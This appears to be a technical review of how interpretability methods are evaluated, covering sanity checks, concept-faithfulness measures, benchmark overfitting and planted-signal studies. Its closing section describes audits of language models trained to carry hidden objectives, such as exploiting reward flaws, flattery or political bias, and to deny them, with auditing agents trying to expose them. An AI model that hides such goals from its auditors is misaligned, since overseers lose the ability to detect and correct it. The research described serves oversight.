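Experimenters can produce different strengths of reliance by making a tag fainter or making it match the label less often. They then need to measure each network's reliance, because the training data alone do not determine it. The average change in predicted probability is a better measure here than the spurious score, which misses changes too small to alter the predicted class. Experimenters should also keep the networks with intermediate results. In the X-ray study, Adebayo and colleagues' thresholds for "spurious" and "normal" models leave no category for a model that uses the tag only some of the time.

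Estimating each point on the curve requires many networks. If a method detects the tag in 19 of 20 networks, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 75 to 99.9 percent. With only one network at each strength, as in the caption experiment, the interval is too wide to be useful. The curve should also include networks that do not use the tag at all, to measure false alarms. To test rankings, experimenters can report how often the method puts two concepts in the right order for different gaps between their reference effects.

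Whether weak reliance matters depends on the decision. If a concept raises the estimated probability of a disease by one percentage point, most patients will get the same diagnosis as before. But if 1 percent of 100,000 patients are close enough to the threshold for that increase to move them across it, 1,000 diagnoses will change. The user therefore has to decide what size of effect matters and look up the detection rate for that size.

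The curve also applies only to one set-up. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the layer, the scaling of the activations and the classifier's settings all affect how noisy the results are, and they advise choosing the number of pictures separately for each new network, layer or implementation. A regulator who has 50 pictures for a concept needs a detection rate measured with 50 pictures, even if the method did much better with 5,000.

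## How methods and measures come to fit the checks

A detection rate measured on planted tags predicts how a method will do on other models only if nobody adjusted the method with those tags in mind. But researchers know the popular checks, and they design new methods to pass them, try several settings until a method passes, or publish a method together with a check they chose themselves. This can lead to better methods, but it also lets more unreliable ones pass, which makes passing weaker evidence that a method is reliable.

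### A saliency method built to pass

Several popular saliency methods failed the randomisation checks that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) proposes a repair called competition for pixels.

Gupta and Arora's repair starts from Gradient ⊙ Input, which multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the predicted label's logit. In some networks these scores add up exactly to the logit, so they treat each score as the pixel's vote for a label. They noticed that the same pixels often count as votes for many labels. In a picture of a handwritten 3, the shape of the 3 was also visible in the maps for "5" and "7". Their method therefore computes a map for every label and compares each pixel's scores across them. It keeps a pixel in the predicted label's map only if its score for that label is the highest positive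 or lowest negative one, and sets all other pixels to zero. If a pixel scores 0.2 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", it disappears from the map for "dog", even when the network's answer is "dog".

When Gupta and Arora randomised any single layer of an image network, the Gradient ⊙ Input map still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, but their new map went almost blank. After training a network on digits with shuffled labels, they could still see the digit 3 in the Gradient ⊙ Input map but not in the new one.

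Their explanation for the blank maps is also a reason not to treat them as strong evidence that the method works. Random weights give roughly random gradients, so each of *k* labels is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score, and the predicted label does so with probability 1/*k*. The photographs come from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, so about one pixel in 1,000 would keep a positive score and about as many would keep a negative one. The randomised network's map would therefore be nearly blank whether or not the trained network's map was right.

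One could make an edge detector pass in a similar way by having it draw the outlines in a photograph when one logit is far above the others and return a blank image when the logits are close together. It would draw outlines for most photographs with a trained network and usually return a blank image with a randomised one, but it would reveal nothing about which parts of a photograph the network used.

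Passing the check shows that Gupta and Arora's new maps depend on the network's weights, which was hard to see in the old maps, but not that the network relies on the remaining pixels. They judged by eye that the new maps were about as good as the old ones. They also argued from a simplified model that competition leaves much of a trained network's map intact, because the predicted label's logit is often two to four times as high as the others. But they didn't test the method on a network when they already knew what it relied on. They called for subtler checks that disrupt the network less.

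Changing a method to pass a randomisation check may also remove correct information, if Yona and Greenfeld are right that a map can stay the same after randomisation and still be correct.

Arora and other co-authors later found a method that did well on a check for the wrong reason (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022, *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*). They studied methods that look for a small part of an image that is enough for the network to give the same label when the rest is grey. But a suitable choice of pixels can also support a wrong label. For one photograph of a bird, the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. With pixels chosen to support "frog", that probability averaged about 0.71 as they were gradually revealed.

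Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, soundness, which a method violates if it can justify labels that the network rejects. One existing method scored well on soundness because it returned the same pixels for every label, so it never selected pixels to support a wrong one. When they changed their own method to do the same, its soundness rose sharply without lowering its score on the original requirement. They call this "cheating", but note that it can happen unintentionally with any measure.

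### Trying settings until one passes

TCAV can also pass a check without any change to its design, because the analyst chooses the layer, the set of random pictures, the linear classifier and the significance threshold, and can try several combinations. If an unreliable method has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck in each setting, and ten settings are independent, its chance of passing in at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Five layers, three random sets, two classifiers and two thresholds already give 60 combinations.

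| Independent settings tried | Chance of at least one lucky pass | Factor by which a pass raises the odds of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 60 | 95% | 1.05 |

The last column assumes that a reliable method passes 95 percent of the time in each setting and that readers hear only that the method passed.

Real settings are correlated, because neighbouring layers often give the same result. If all ten settings always agreed, the chance of a lucky pass would stay at 5 percent. Whatever the correlation, the chance can't exceed 50 percent, which is ten times 5 percent.

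This can happen even when everyone is honest. If the method fails at the first layer an analyst tries, she may reasonably suspect that the network encodes the concept at a different depth, so she tries other layers until the method gives the right answer. But she can't choose the layer this way on a medical model, because she doesn't know the right answer. The method will then probably do worse than it did in the check, even if it is fairly good.

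Oikarinen and colleagues found that whether a metric for neuron descriptions passed their tests could depend on the settings. A metric called WPMI passed with some settings and failed with others, so they classified it as borderline. Correlation passed easily when they drew the inputs at random. But when half of the sample came from the inputs that activate the neuron most, as in some earlier studies, correlation detected superfluous labels for only 60 percent of neurons, short of the 90 percent they required.

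### When the authors also choose the test

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that for any explanation method, someone can construct a measure that ranks it first by scoring other explanations on how close they come to that method's output. The bias in such a measure is obvious, but it can be harder to see in measures that are commonly used. For example, occlusion scores each word in a text by how much the prediction changes when that word is removed. One common measure removes the top-scoring word and checks whether the network's decision changes. Zhou and Shah prove that no other method can beat occlusion on this measure, so the result of a comparison based on it is known in advance.

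The problem is widespread among methods that discover concepts automatically. In these methods, an algorithm looks for recurring patterns in a layer's activations, without pictures of stripes or other examples from the analyst. It gives each pattern an importance, and people work out afterwards what the patterns represent. In their 2026 conference paper *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja found that each new method of this kind came with a new measure of faithfulness, and that nobody had compared the measures. Some measures grey out parts of the image, others fill them in with plausible content, and others set a concept to zero inside the network.

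The choice of measure can change which method ranks higher. HU-MCD's developers reported that it was more faithful than its predecessor, MCD, based on a measure that hides parts of the image. On Kumar and Ahuja's measure, HU-MCD was better when both methods used few concepts, but MCD was better when they used more.

### Testing the measures with random explanations

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures themselves by applying them to explanations whose relative quality was known. They used a network that recognises 101 kinds of object. Its final layer is linear, so each class has a weight vector, and the class's logit is the dot product of that vector with the activations, plus a constant. They could therefore write down a perfect explanation with one concept per class, using the direction of the class's weight vector as the concept's direction and the vector's length as its importance.

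They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally replaced the concepts too. A sensible measure should give a perfect score to the first explanation and worse scores to the others. Each measure uses the explanation to reconstruct the network's output. The percentages in the table show how often the reconstruction had the same top class as the network.

| Explanation | ICE-Eval | C-SHAP-Eval | SURF | SURF's probability error |
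|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Right concepts, random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Everything random | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ICE-Eval rebuilds the activations from the concepts and feeds them through the network's final layer. Its score changed when the concepts were random, but it can't change when the importances are random because the calculation doesn't use them. Even a perfect ICE-Eval score therefore gives no information about how much each concept matters.

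C-SHAP-Eval also does not use the importances. It trains a small network of about a million parameters to rebuild the activations, and it scored a random explanation far higher than a perfect one. The high agreement on random explanations was superficial, because their average logit error was 168, compared with about 2 for the perfect explanation. A second version, trained to reduce logit error, scored about 6 percent on all three explanations.

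Some of this may be due to the training. Kumar and Ahuja trained these small networks themselves, starting with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times their optimiser's usual default, though they lowered it whenever progress stalled. Better training might have improved the 9 percent for the perfect explanation, but it wouldn't have made the measure sensitive to the importances.

Their alternative, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), multiplies the amount of each concept in an image by the concept's importance for a class and adds up the results:

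reconstructed logit for class *i* = Σₖ (importance of concept *k* for class *i*) × (amount of concept *k* in the image)

If an image contains 3 units of one concept with importance 2 and 1 unit of another with importance 0.5, the reconstructed logit is 6.5. If the network's logit is 7, the error is 0.5. SURF averages these errors over all classes. It also converts the logits to probabilities and calculates how much of the probability the reconstruction puts on different classes than the network does. For example, if the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the reconstruction gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, this second error is 0.2.

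The reconstruction is deliberately simple. Kumar and Ahuja argue that it should reflect the reasoning a person would use to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that step needs a million extra parameters, the concepts do not explain the output by themselves.

SURF also passed a check that its own authors chose. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* notes in the supplement to its 2025 preprint that with the perfect explanation, SURF's formula is exactly the network's final layer, apart from the constant. Its perfect score was therefore certain, though any good measure should give a perfect explanation a perfect score. SURF also had to react to random importances because it uses them, but the size of the reaction depends on how the researchers score the result. With random importances, the top class still matched for 97.5 percent of images, and only the other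 scores revealed the problem.

The check also doesn't test whether an explanation ranks concepts for the same class correctly, because each class had only one concept.

### What SURF found about existing methods

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to test seven methods for discovering concepts, with five concepts per class. The table shows the results for the same network, along with the random explanation from the earlier check.

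| Method | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| Random explanation, one concept per class | 1.3% | 0.883 |

Kumar and Ahuja concluded that none of the methods was faithful, including some that earlier evaluations had rated highly. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did no better than the random explanation on probability error. But CRAFT usually got the top class right, so someone who only wants to know why the network predicted "dog" might still find its explanation useful. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that errors on other classes are large partly because most of the methods find a class's concepts using only pictures of that class, so the concepts describe other pictures badly.

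ICE's error is large partly because ICE uses TCAV scores as its importances, and SURF multiplies by them as if they measured the size of an effect. The error therefore confirms that the scores are poor weights, but they could still have the right sign or rank concepts correctly.

The pattern was similar on two other tasks. On a network that predicts facial attributes, only ICE, MCD and the sparse autoencoder did much better than chance. On a network that estimates age, even the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average. The sparse autoencoder also kept its lead in object recognition on two other networks, although its probability error on one of them was 0.567.

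SURF applies only to the final layer, where the output is a weighted sum of the activations. At earlier layers, the output depends nonlinearly on the activations, so a weighted sum of concepts can be wrong even if the concepts and their importances are reasonable. Analysts often use TCAV on earlier layers, and SURF can't show whether those scores are right.

### Metrics that barely notice wrong labels

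Most metrics for neuron descriptions failed the label tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, even though the tests changed the labels drastically. One test removed half of the correct labels, and the other doubled the number of labels by adding wrong ones. A metric passed a test only if its score fell by at least a thousandth of its range for more than 90 percent of neurons.

The failures occur mostly with rare concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to hummingbirds, which appear in 10 of 10,000 pictures, and the labels are perfect. Removing half of the hummingbird labels creates 5 errors. Accuracy, the share of pictures where the label and the neuron agree, falls from 1 to 0.9995, because the other 9,990 pictures still count as correct. The F1-score leaves out pictures that have no label and get no response from the neuron, so it falls from 1 to 0.67. In the experiments, accuracy detected the missing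 labels for 24 percent of neurons, while the F1-score detected them for 94 percent.

A developer who used accuracy to compare descriptions could therefore get nearly perfect scores for bad ones.

### When fitting a method to a check is good engineering

Zhou and Shah argue that if a score represents the quality of an explanation, it makes sense to search directly for the explanation with the best score. Similarly, a car maker who designs brakes to pass a stopping-distance test ends up with better brakes, because drivers want cars that stop quickly.

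They tried this on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One of their two measures removes words in order of importance and records how far the prediction falls. The other adds words to an empty text in the same order and records how closely the prediction approaches the original. Their algorithm ranks the words one at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. Its combined score was 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method they tested, and 0.006 for random explanations.

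The obvious worry is that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it (Goodhart's law). Zhou and Shah therefore also tested their explanations on other measures and on tasks with known answers. The explanations did well on average and were competitive with existing methods, and they concluded that their findings "largely dispel every concern". These results are good evidence, but the main study covers only one network and one kind of text.

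Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, are less optimistic about the same two measures. They greatly increased a model's scores on both without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. This is possible because both measures use texts with words missing, which a model can treat differently from normal texts. The researchers also inflated the scores on another set of measures that was meant to prevent such tricks.

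The two studies are compatible because Zhou and Shah kept the model fixed and searched for better explanations, while Hsia and colleagues obtained better scores for the same explanations. An engineer working on a fixed model can benefit from the first approach, but a regulator should be wary if the company that trained the model knows which measure the regulator will use.

The engineering argument is therefore sound to the extent that the check tests what the user wants. A method fitted to a planted-tag check may become very good at finding tags, which is useful to a hospital worried about tags. The randomisation check that Gupta and Arora aimed to pass tests only a small part of what makes an explanation correct.

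### Held-out checks and independent testers

Zhou and Shah's case is persuasive because they tested their explanations on measures they had not optimised for. Developers of concept importance methods can do the same by holding out a check that they don't use while working on the method. If they choose the best of ten settings on one group of networks and then test only that setting on a new group, the chance of a lucky pass is again 5 percent.

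Testing a method on new networks with the same hospital tag guards against settings that worked by luck, but it doesn't show whether the method works only for tags. To detect that, the held-out check must include other kinds of features, such as a change in contrast or a concept that overlaps with others.

Oikarinen and colleagues took both precautions. They chose their metrics' settings on 5 percent of the neurons and reported results on the other 95 percent. They also ran a second test, on neurons whose function they knew, to check that each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. The five metrics that had passed the label tests all did better than the rest, though the weakest of the five scored 0.814 and the best of the others 0.809. Since the second test works differently, this agreement makes the label tests more credible. But both kinds of test missed a fault in cosine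 similarity, which passed the label tests and came second in the second test even though it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

Developers can also fix the settings and the rule for passing before they see any results. For TCAV, this would include the layer, the number of pictures, the classifier and the threshold. If the best layer differs between networks, they can fix a rule for choosing it that doesn't require knowing the right answer, such as always using the layer where the CAV is most accurate. Alternatively, they can report the results for every setting. With ten independent settings and a 5 percent chance of a lucky pass in each, an unreliable method would pass in three or more only about 1 percent of the time.

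Gupta and colleagues also tested a deliberately bad method, a saliency map that is a blob in the middle of the image, whatever the image shows. On one established measure, it beat all five earlier methods they tested, probably because objects in photographs tend to be near the centre.

Independent testers have less reason to choose a check that favours a particular method, but they may not run every method well. Kumar and Ahuja tested methods that other people had developed, using the developers' code for most of them. However, they had to rewrite a missing part of CDISCO, and for ConceptSHAP they used a third party's version, which they corrected. These two methods came last in object recognition. That may be a coincidence, but it would be fairer to let developers prepare their own methods and hand them over with the settings fixed. The testers would choose the networks and concepts and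 keep them secret until the test was over.

Once the testers publish the details, developers can start fitting their methods to that check too, so the next round needs new features. New tags and patterns are easy to make, but for natural concepts the testers would also have to measure a new reference effect each time.

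## Whether a method that finds known signals finds unknown ones

TCAV needs a set of example pictures, and in a planted-feature check the person who supplies them normally knows which concept to choose, but the user of a real model may not. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and has to judge whether it is fit for use. The model relies on a hospital tag, but she does not know this. They designed their X-ray study to find out whether explanations would help her.

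### Three planted signals

The study used hand X-rays from five age groups, knee X-rays showing five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted signals were a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background, and each marked a single class. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks per condition from different random starting weights. They used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on the planted signal and which were normal.

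They then compared explanations in three ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | A reliant network's explanation of an image with the signal, and the correct explanation | Similar |
| Cause for concern | A reliant and a normal network's explanations of images without the signal | Different |
| False alarm | A reliant and a normal network's explanations of images with the signal | Different |

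The cause-for-concern measure tests explanations under the engineer's conditions. She has no reason to collect tagged X-rays, so she looks at ordinary ones, and she could notice a problem only if the model's explanations differed from those of a model that doesn't rely on the tag.

For TCAV on the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect to judge age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. Each concept had 325 images and 100 repeated CAVs. Adebayo and colleagues compared the scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

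TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when it tested for them, but missed the blur even when it tested for blur. This was a real miss, because the spurious score had shown that these networks relied on the blur, and a check that used only tags and stripes would not have revealed it. Saliency maps had the same weakness. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to the correct map was 0.65 to 0.81 with the tag but at most 0.21 with the blur, on a scale where 1 means identical.

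When the researchers excluded the planted concept and compared only the scores for parts of the hand, they found no significant difference between reliant and normal networks for any of the three signals. An engineer could therefore have tested every concept on a radiologist's list and seen nothing unusual.

However, the test could easily have missed a moderate shift. If it compares six concept scores from each of two networks, the result is significant at the 0.05 level only when the two sets of scores are almost completely separate. But the engineer would also have trouble noticing a moderate shift, especially without a normal network for comparison.

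Adebayo and colleagues reported that TCAV raised fewer false alarms than saliency maps. When a normal network received an image with a tag, its saliency map often highlighted the tag even though the network did not rely on it. For dogs, the normal networks' plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the map that would be correct for a reliant network, higher than the 0.71 for the reliant networks' own maps. TCAV gave no sign that the normal networks relied on the planted signals.

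The evidence for this advantage is less clear than the rest of the study. As defined, the false alarm measure compares a normal network with a reliant one, so the nonsignificant difference that Adebayo and colleagues report should count against TCAV. Their favourable reading makes sense only if the test made a different comparison, such as between the tag's score in normal networks and a neutral value. In Schrouff and colleagues' bar experiment, TCAV marked an unnecessary colour as influential, which is another reason not to assume that its false alarms are rare.

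### Why the other concepts give no warning

TCAV computes each concept's score separately, even when one chart shows them all. Suppose a layer represents bone maturity on one axis and the tag on another. In a normal network, the gradient of the pre-puberty logit is (1, 0), so only bone maturity affects the logit. In a network that relies on the tag, the gradient is (0.2, 5), so the tag has a much larger effect than bone maturity. The table shows the logit's sensitivity to three possible CAVs.

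| CAV | Normal network | Reliant network |
|---|---|---|
| Bones, (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Tag, (0, 1) | 0 | 5.0 |
| Bones, slightly mixed with the tag, (0.98, 0.2) | 0.98 | 1.2 |

The sensitivity to the bones is positive in both networks, so if other inputs behave the same way, the TCAV score for the bones is 1 in both. The average sensitivity would drop from 1.0 to 0.2, but the engineer would need the normal network for comparison to recognise the drop. With the mixed CAV, the bones appear slightly more important in the network that mostly ignores them.

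A method that scores named concepts cannot report one that nobody has named. This is a limit on what the method does, so more accurate CAVs or more example pictures would not remove it. An analyst's chance of finding a signal is therefore a product:

P(signal found) = P(analyst names it) × P(method detects it, given that she names it)

A planted-feature check usually measures only how often a method detects a signal that the experimenter names, because she planted the signal and knows to test for it. An analyst looking for unknown signals must also think of the right ones to test. Suppose TCAV detects 95 percent of the signals that an analyst names, but her list contains the right one in only 20 percent of cases. She will find 19 percent of the signals. Raising the detection rate to 99 percent would increase this to 19.8 percent, while doubling the coverage of her list would increase it to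 38 percent.

A clean result is then little reassurance. Suppose three models in ten rely on some artefact and, for simplicity, that the others never cause a false alarm. If the analyst knows which artefact to test for, a clean result lowers the probability that the model relies on it from 0.30 to 0.02. If she can test only for what is on her list, a clean result lowers the probability that the model relies on any artefact only to 0.26.

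A user could test a longer list of concepts, but she also has to test each one against the right class, as Adebayo and colleagues point out in their advice. With 200 concepts and five classes, there are 1,000 tests. At a significance level of 0.05, these would produce about 50 false alarms for a model that relies on none of the concepts. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also make weak reliance harder to detect.

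Methods that discover concepts automatically do not need a list of concepts. Adebayo and colleagues examined ACE, which cuts images into segments, groups similar segments, and scores the groups with TCAV. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the images they tried, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur. That may be enough to find the tag, since ten clean segments from 40 X-rays could still form a group, but someone would then have to recognise the group as a hospital tag. A blurred background may not produce a segment that anyone could recognise.

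### What people decided with the explanations

The researchers also tested whether people could use the explanations. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). A randomly chosen group received a warning about possible spurious signals. The explanations came from SmoothGrad (a saliency method), TCAV, or influence functions, which show the training images that most affected a prediction. A control condition showed only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

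| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The reliant model's median rating was below the midpoint of the scale only among participants who had both the warning and TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only these participants rejected the model, and that none of the explanations was effective without the warning.

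This is good evidence that unwarned users are at risk of approving a bad model, but the medians do not show that the warning helped participants use TCAV to tell the models apart. With TCAV, the median ratings of the normal and reliant models differed by one point with or without the warning. The warning lowered both ratings by one point, which brought the reliant model's rating below the midpoint. Warned participants may have been more suspicious of everything they saw.

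The explanations were of some use even without a warning. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the reliant model one point lower than the normal one, while the unwarned control group rated both at 4. These differences are small on a coarse scale, and warned participants in the control condition even rated the reliant model one point higher. It is also unclear how the results would apply to hospitals, because about a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning and all of them judged a dog classifier.

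### Information that people cannot see

An explanation may contain evidence of a problem even if people fail to notice it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) tested this by replacing the human user with a classifier. The classifier is given an explanation and predicts whether it came from a reliant or a normal network. The method's score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance level.

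They used two collections of computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and added a small square, a vertical stripe or image-wide noise to the images. For each artefact they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks with different starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30, so it had to recognise reliance in networks it had never seen.

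All the tested methods beat guessing overall. On dSprites, the classifier's accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 with Integrated Gradients (a saliency method), 0.80 to 0.89 with influential training examples, and 0.71 to 0.74 with concept extraction. On 3dshapes, accuracy was higher with saliency maps (0.99 to 1.00) but lower with concept extraction (0.57 to 0.72).

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the three measures from the X-ray study. The measures define similarity differently for each type of explanation, so a score of 0.6 for saliency maps can't be compared with a 0.6 for concepts. The measures also have no built-in baseline. To show this, the researchers constructed ideal saliency maps, which highlight exactly what the network uses, and maps of pure noise. The known-signal measure gave the ideal maps 1.000 and the noise 0.965. The researchers' classifier separated the two much more clearly,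 with an accuracy of 0.823 for the ideal maps and 0.512 for the noise.

The demonstration is somewhat unfair to the X-ray study, because Adebayo and colleagues did provide a baseline for saliency maps. They measured a similarity of practically zero between two images of random noise. Cardozo and colleagues probably got 0.965 because of how they produced and scaled their maps. For concepts, they also replaced the X-ray study's statistical test with their own distance measure.

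The cause-for-concern measure still needs a baseline. With three of the four saliency methods, the similarity between the maps of reliant and normal networks on ordinary hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb. Whether this should alarm the engineer depends on how similar the maps of two normal networks are. The result is not unusual if they also score about 0.37, but the reliant network stands out clearly if they score 0.80.

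The overall accuracy makes the reply look stronger than it is for concept methods, because that accuracy is measured partly on images that contain the artefact. A user who doesn't know about the artefact may have only images without it. The ranges in the table cover images from the class that the artefact marks and from other classes.

| Dataset and artefact | Overall accuracy, concept extraction | Images with the artefact | Images without it |
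|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.58–0.65 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.71 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.60–0.62 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.74 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.65 |
| 3dshapes, square | 0.60 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.53–0.56 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.72 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.64–0.65 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.57 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.57–0.60 |

Without the artefact, accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.65. The lowest figures may be no better than guessing, since the margins of error are as large as 0.04. But most seem to be above 0.5, and Cardozo and colleagues admit they have no clear explanation. Learning the artefact apparently changes how a network represents unrelated concepts, so the scores of other concepts may contain some information about an unnamed signal.

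Weak evidence from each image could also add up. If a classifier is correct on 60 percent of images and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 images will be correct about 98 percent of the time. Errors on the same network are unlikely to be independent, because one unusual network can cause errors on every image, so the true figure would be lower.

This information would be hard to use in practice. The experimenters train the classifier on dozens of networks that they know rely on an artefact, then test it on the same artefact, so the signal is unknown only to the imagined user. The engineer has one model and no faulty copies, and if she knew which artefact to plant in such copies, she could test for it directly. A harder experiment would train the classifier on squares and stripes and test it on noise. Success there would be much better evidence that a method can reveal signals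 nobody anticipated.

Concept extraction also differs from TCAV because it predicts the value of each concept from a network's activations, and so measures only what the network encodes. The artefact also seems to have been one of the extracted concepts. Cardozo and colleagues say results were better on images with the artefact because its presence is easier to extract from networks that rely on it. In their constructed example of an ideal concept extractor, which reports only the class and whether the artefact is present, accuracy on images without the artefact was exactly 0.500.

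Their results are therefore consistent with the user study. People who were not warned failed to recognise a reliant model, while a classifier given many labelled examples could recognise one from explanations that look normal to people. The engineer still has a problem until someone finds a way for her to use the information in those explanations without the labelled examples.

### Stark and subtle anomalies

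Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supply the baseline that the cause-for-concern measure lacks. They trained 12 normal image networks that differ only in their random seed, and measured how much the explanations of a suspect network differ from theirs:

anomaly score = (average distance from the suspect's explanations to the normal ones) / (average distance between normal ones)

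If explanations from normal networks differ from one another by 0.30 on average, and the suspect network's explanations differ from them by 0.36, the suspect's score is 0.36/0.30, or 1.2. A method detects the suspect if the suspect's average score over 50 ordinary photographs is higher than that of every normal network. The test requires a set of networks known to be normal, but no one has to name the problem.

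The five methods tested were four saliency methods and Caricatures, which generates a picture of what a layer responds to in an image. None of them scored named concepts, so the results apply to TCAV only by analogy. The 24 suspect networks had either stark or subtle anomalies. Stark anomalies, such as those caused by training on very noisy images, usually lowered a network's ordinary accuracy noticeably. Subtle anomalies mostly affected a network's behavior on special inputs. All five methods detected nearly all the stark anomalies. The table shows how many networks with subtle anomalies each method detected.

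| Method | Backdoor (6 networks) | Class number written on training images (4) | Training on blurred faces (1) | One class missing from training (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A backdoor is a trigger, here a small change to the pixels, that makes a network misclassify any image containing it. Caricatures found the backdoor in all six backdoored networks, but found the written class numbers in only one of the four networks that had learned from them. Integrated Gradients did the opposite. A developer who tested either method only on the signal it finds would have reported a perfect result without learning whether the method could find the other signal. No method found the missing classes or the blurred faces.

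The exact counts depend on the measure of distance between pictures. With another measure, Guided Backpropagation found one backdoored network instead of four, but the contrast between stark and subtle anomalies persisted with all three measures the researchers tried. A single detection is also weak evidence, because a normal network with a new random seed would rank above the other 12 at least about one time in 13.

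Integrated Gradients' success with the written numbers partly supports Cardozo and colleagues, since the 50 photographs did not contain the numbers. But the method had trouble identifying which inputs were affected, so an engineer could learn that a network is unusual without learning why. Denain and Steinhardt gave it 40 photographs with a number and 40 without, and checked how often a photograph with a number got a higher anomaly score than one without. This happened 42 percent of the time for the network with numbers on every training image, slightly worse than guessing, and 77 to 85 percent of the time for the other three networks.

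The researchers designed the tests to be easy and write that "we cannot draw strong conclusions when methods pass them". The normal networks were nearly identical except for their seed, whereas real models also differ in architecture and training data, which would make an anomaly harder to distinguish. Half of the backdoors affected 30 to 50 percent of the training data, so they were less well hidden than real ones might be. Detecting a stark anomaly also has limited practical value, because a drop in accuracy would already have alerted the user.

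### Audits with hidden behaviours

Researchers who audit language models have tested the search for unknown problems more directly. They train a model to behave badly in a specific way, and auditors who haven't been told what it is try to find it. In the best-known of these auditing games, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide this objective. Three of four teams discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). A human team can play only once per model, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents can start afresh every time, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that its agents also uncovered a model's hidden goal.

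Sheshadri and colleagues used such an agent to compare auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appeared in many conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in particular contexts. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All had further training not to confess.

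The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a target model and use one additional tool, but it did not know which behaviour to look for. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the target. The most successful one had the target continue pieces of plain text and raised the success rate to 58.0 percent.

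The tools closest to concept scores were sparse autoencoders, whose features came with short descriptions. Because of these descriptions, the auditor does not have to name a concept first, as she does with TCAV. Sparse autoencoders show which features are active, but not how much the output depends on them. In these audits they helped little with any of the four combinations of training methods.

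The sparse autoencoder did help with one behaviour, scepticism towards proposals to regulate AI. For one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and noticed the bias. However, this model was one of the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools, including the filter that selects which features the agent sees. The improvement is therefore less convincing than it would be on a new model. Several other tools did better, succeeding in 14 or 15 runs.

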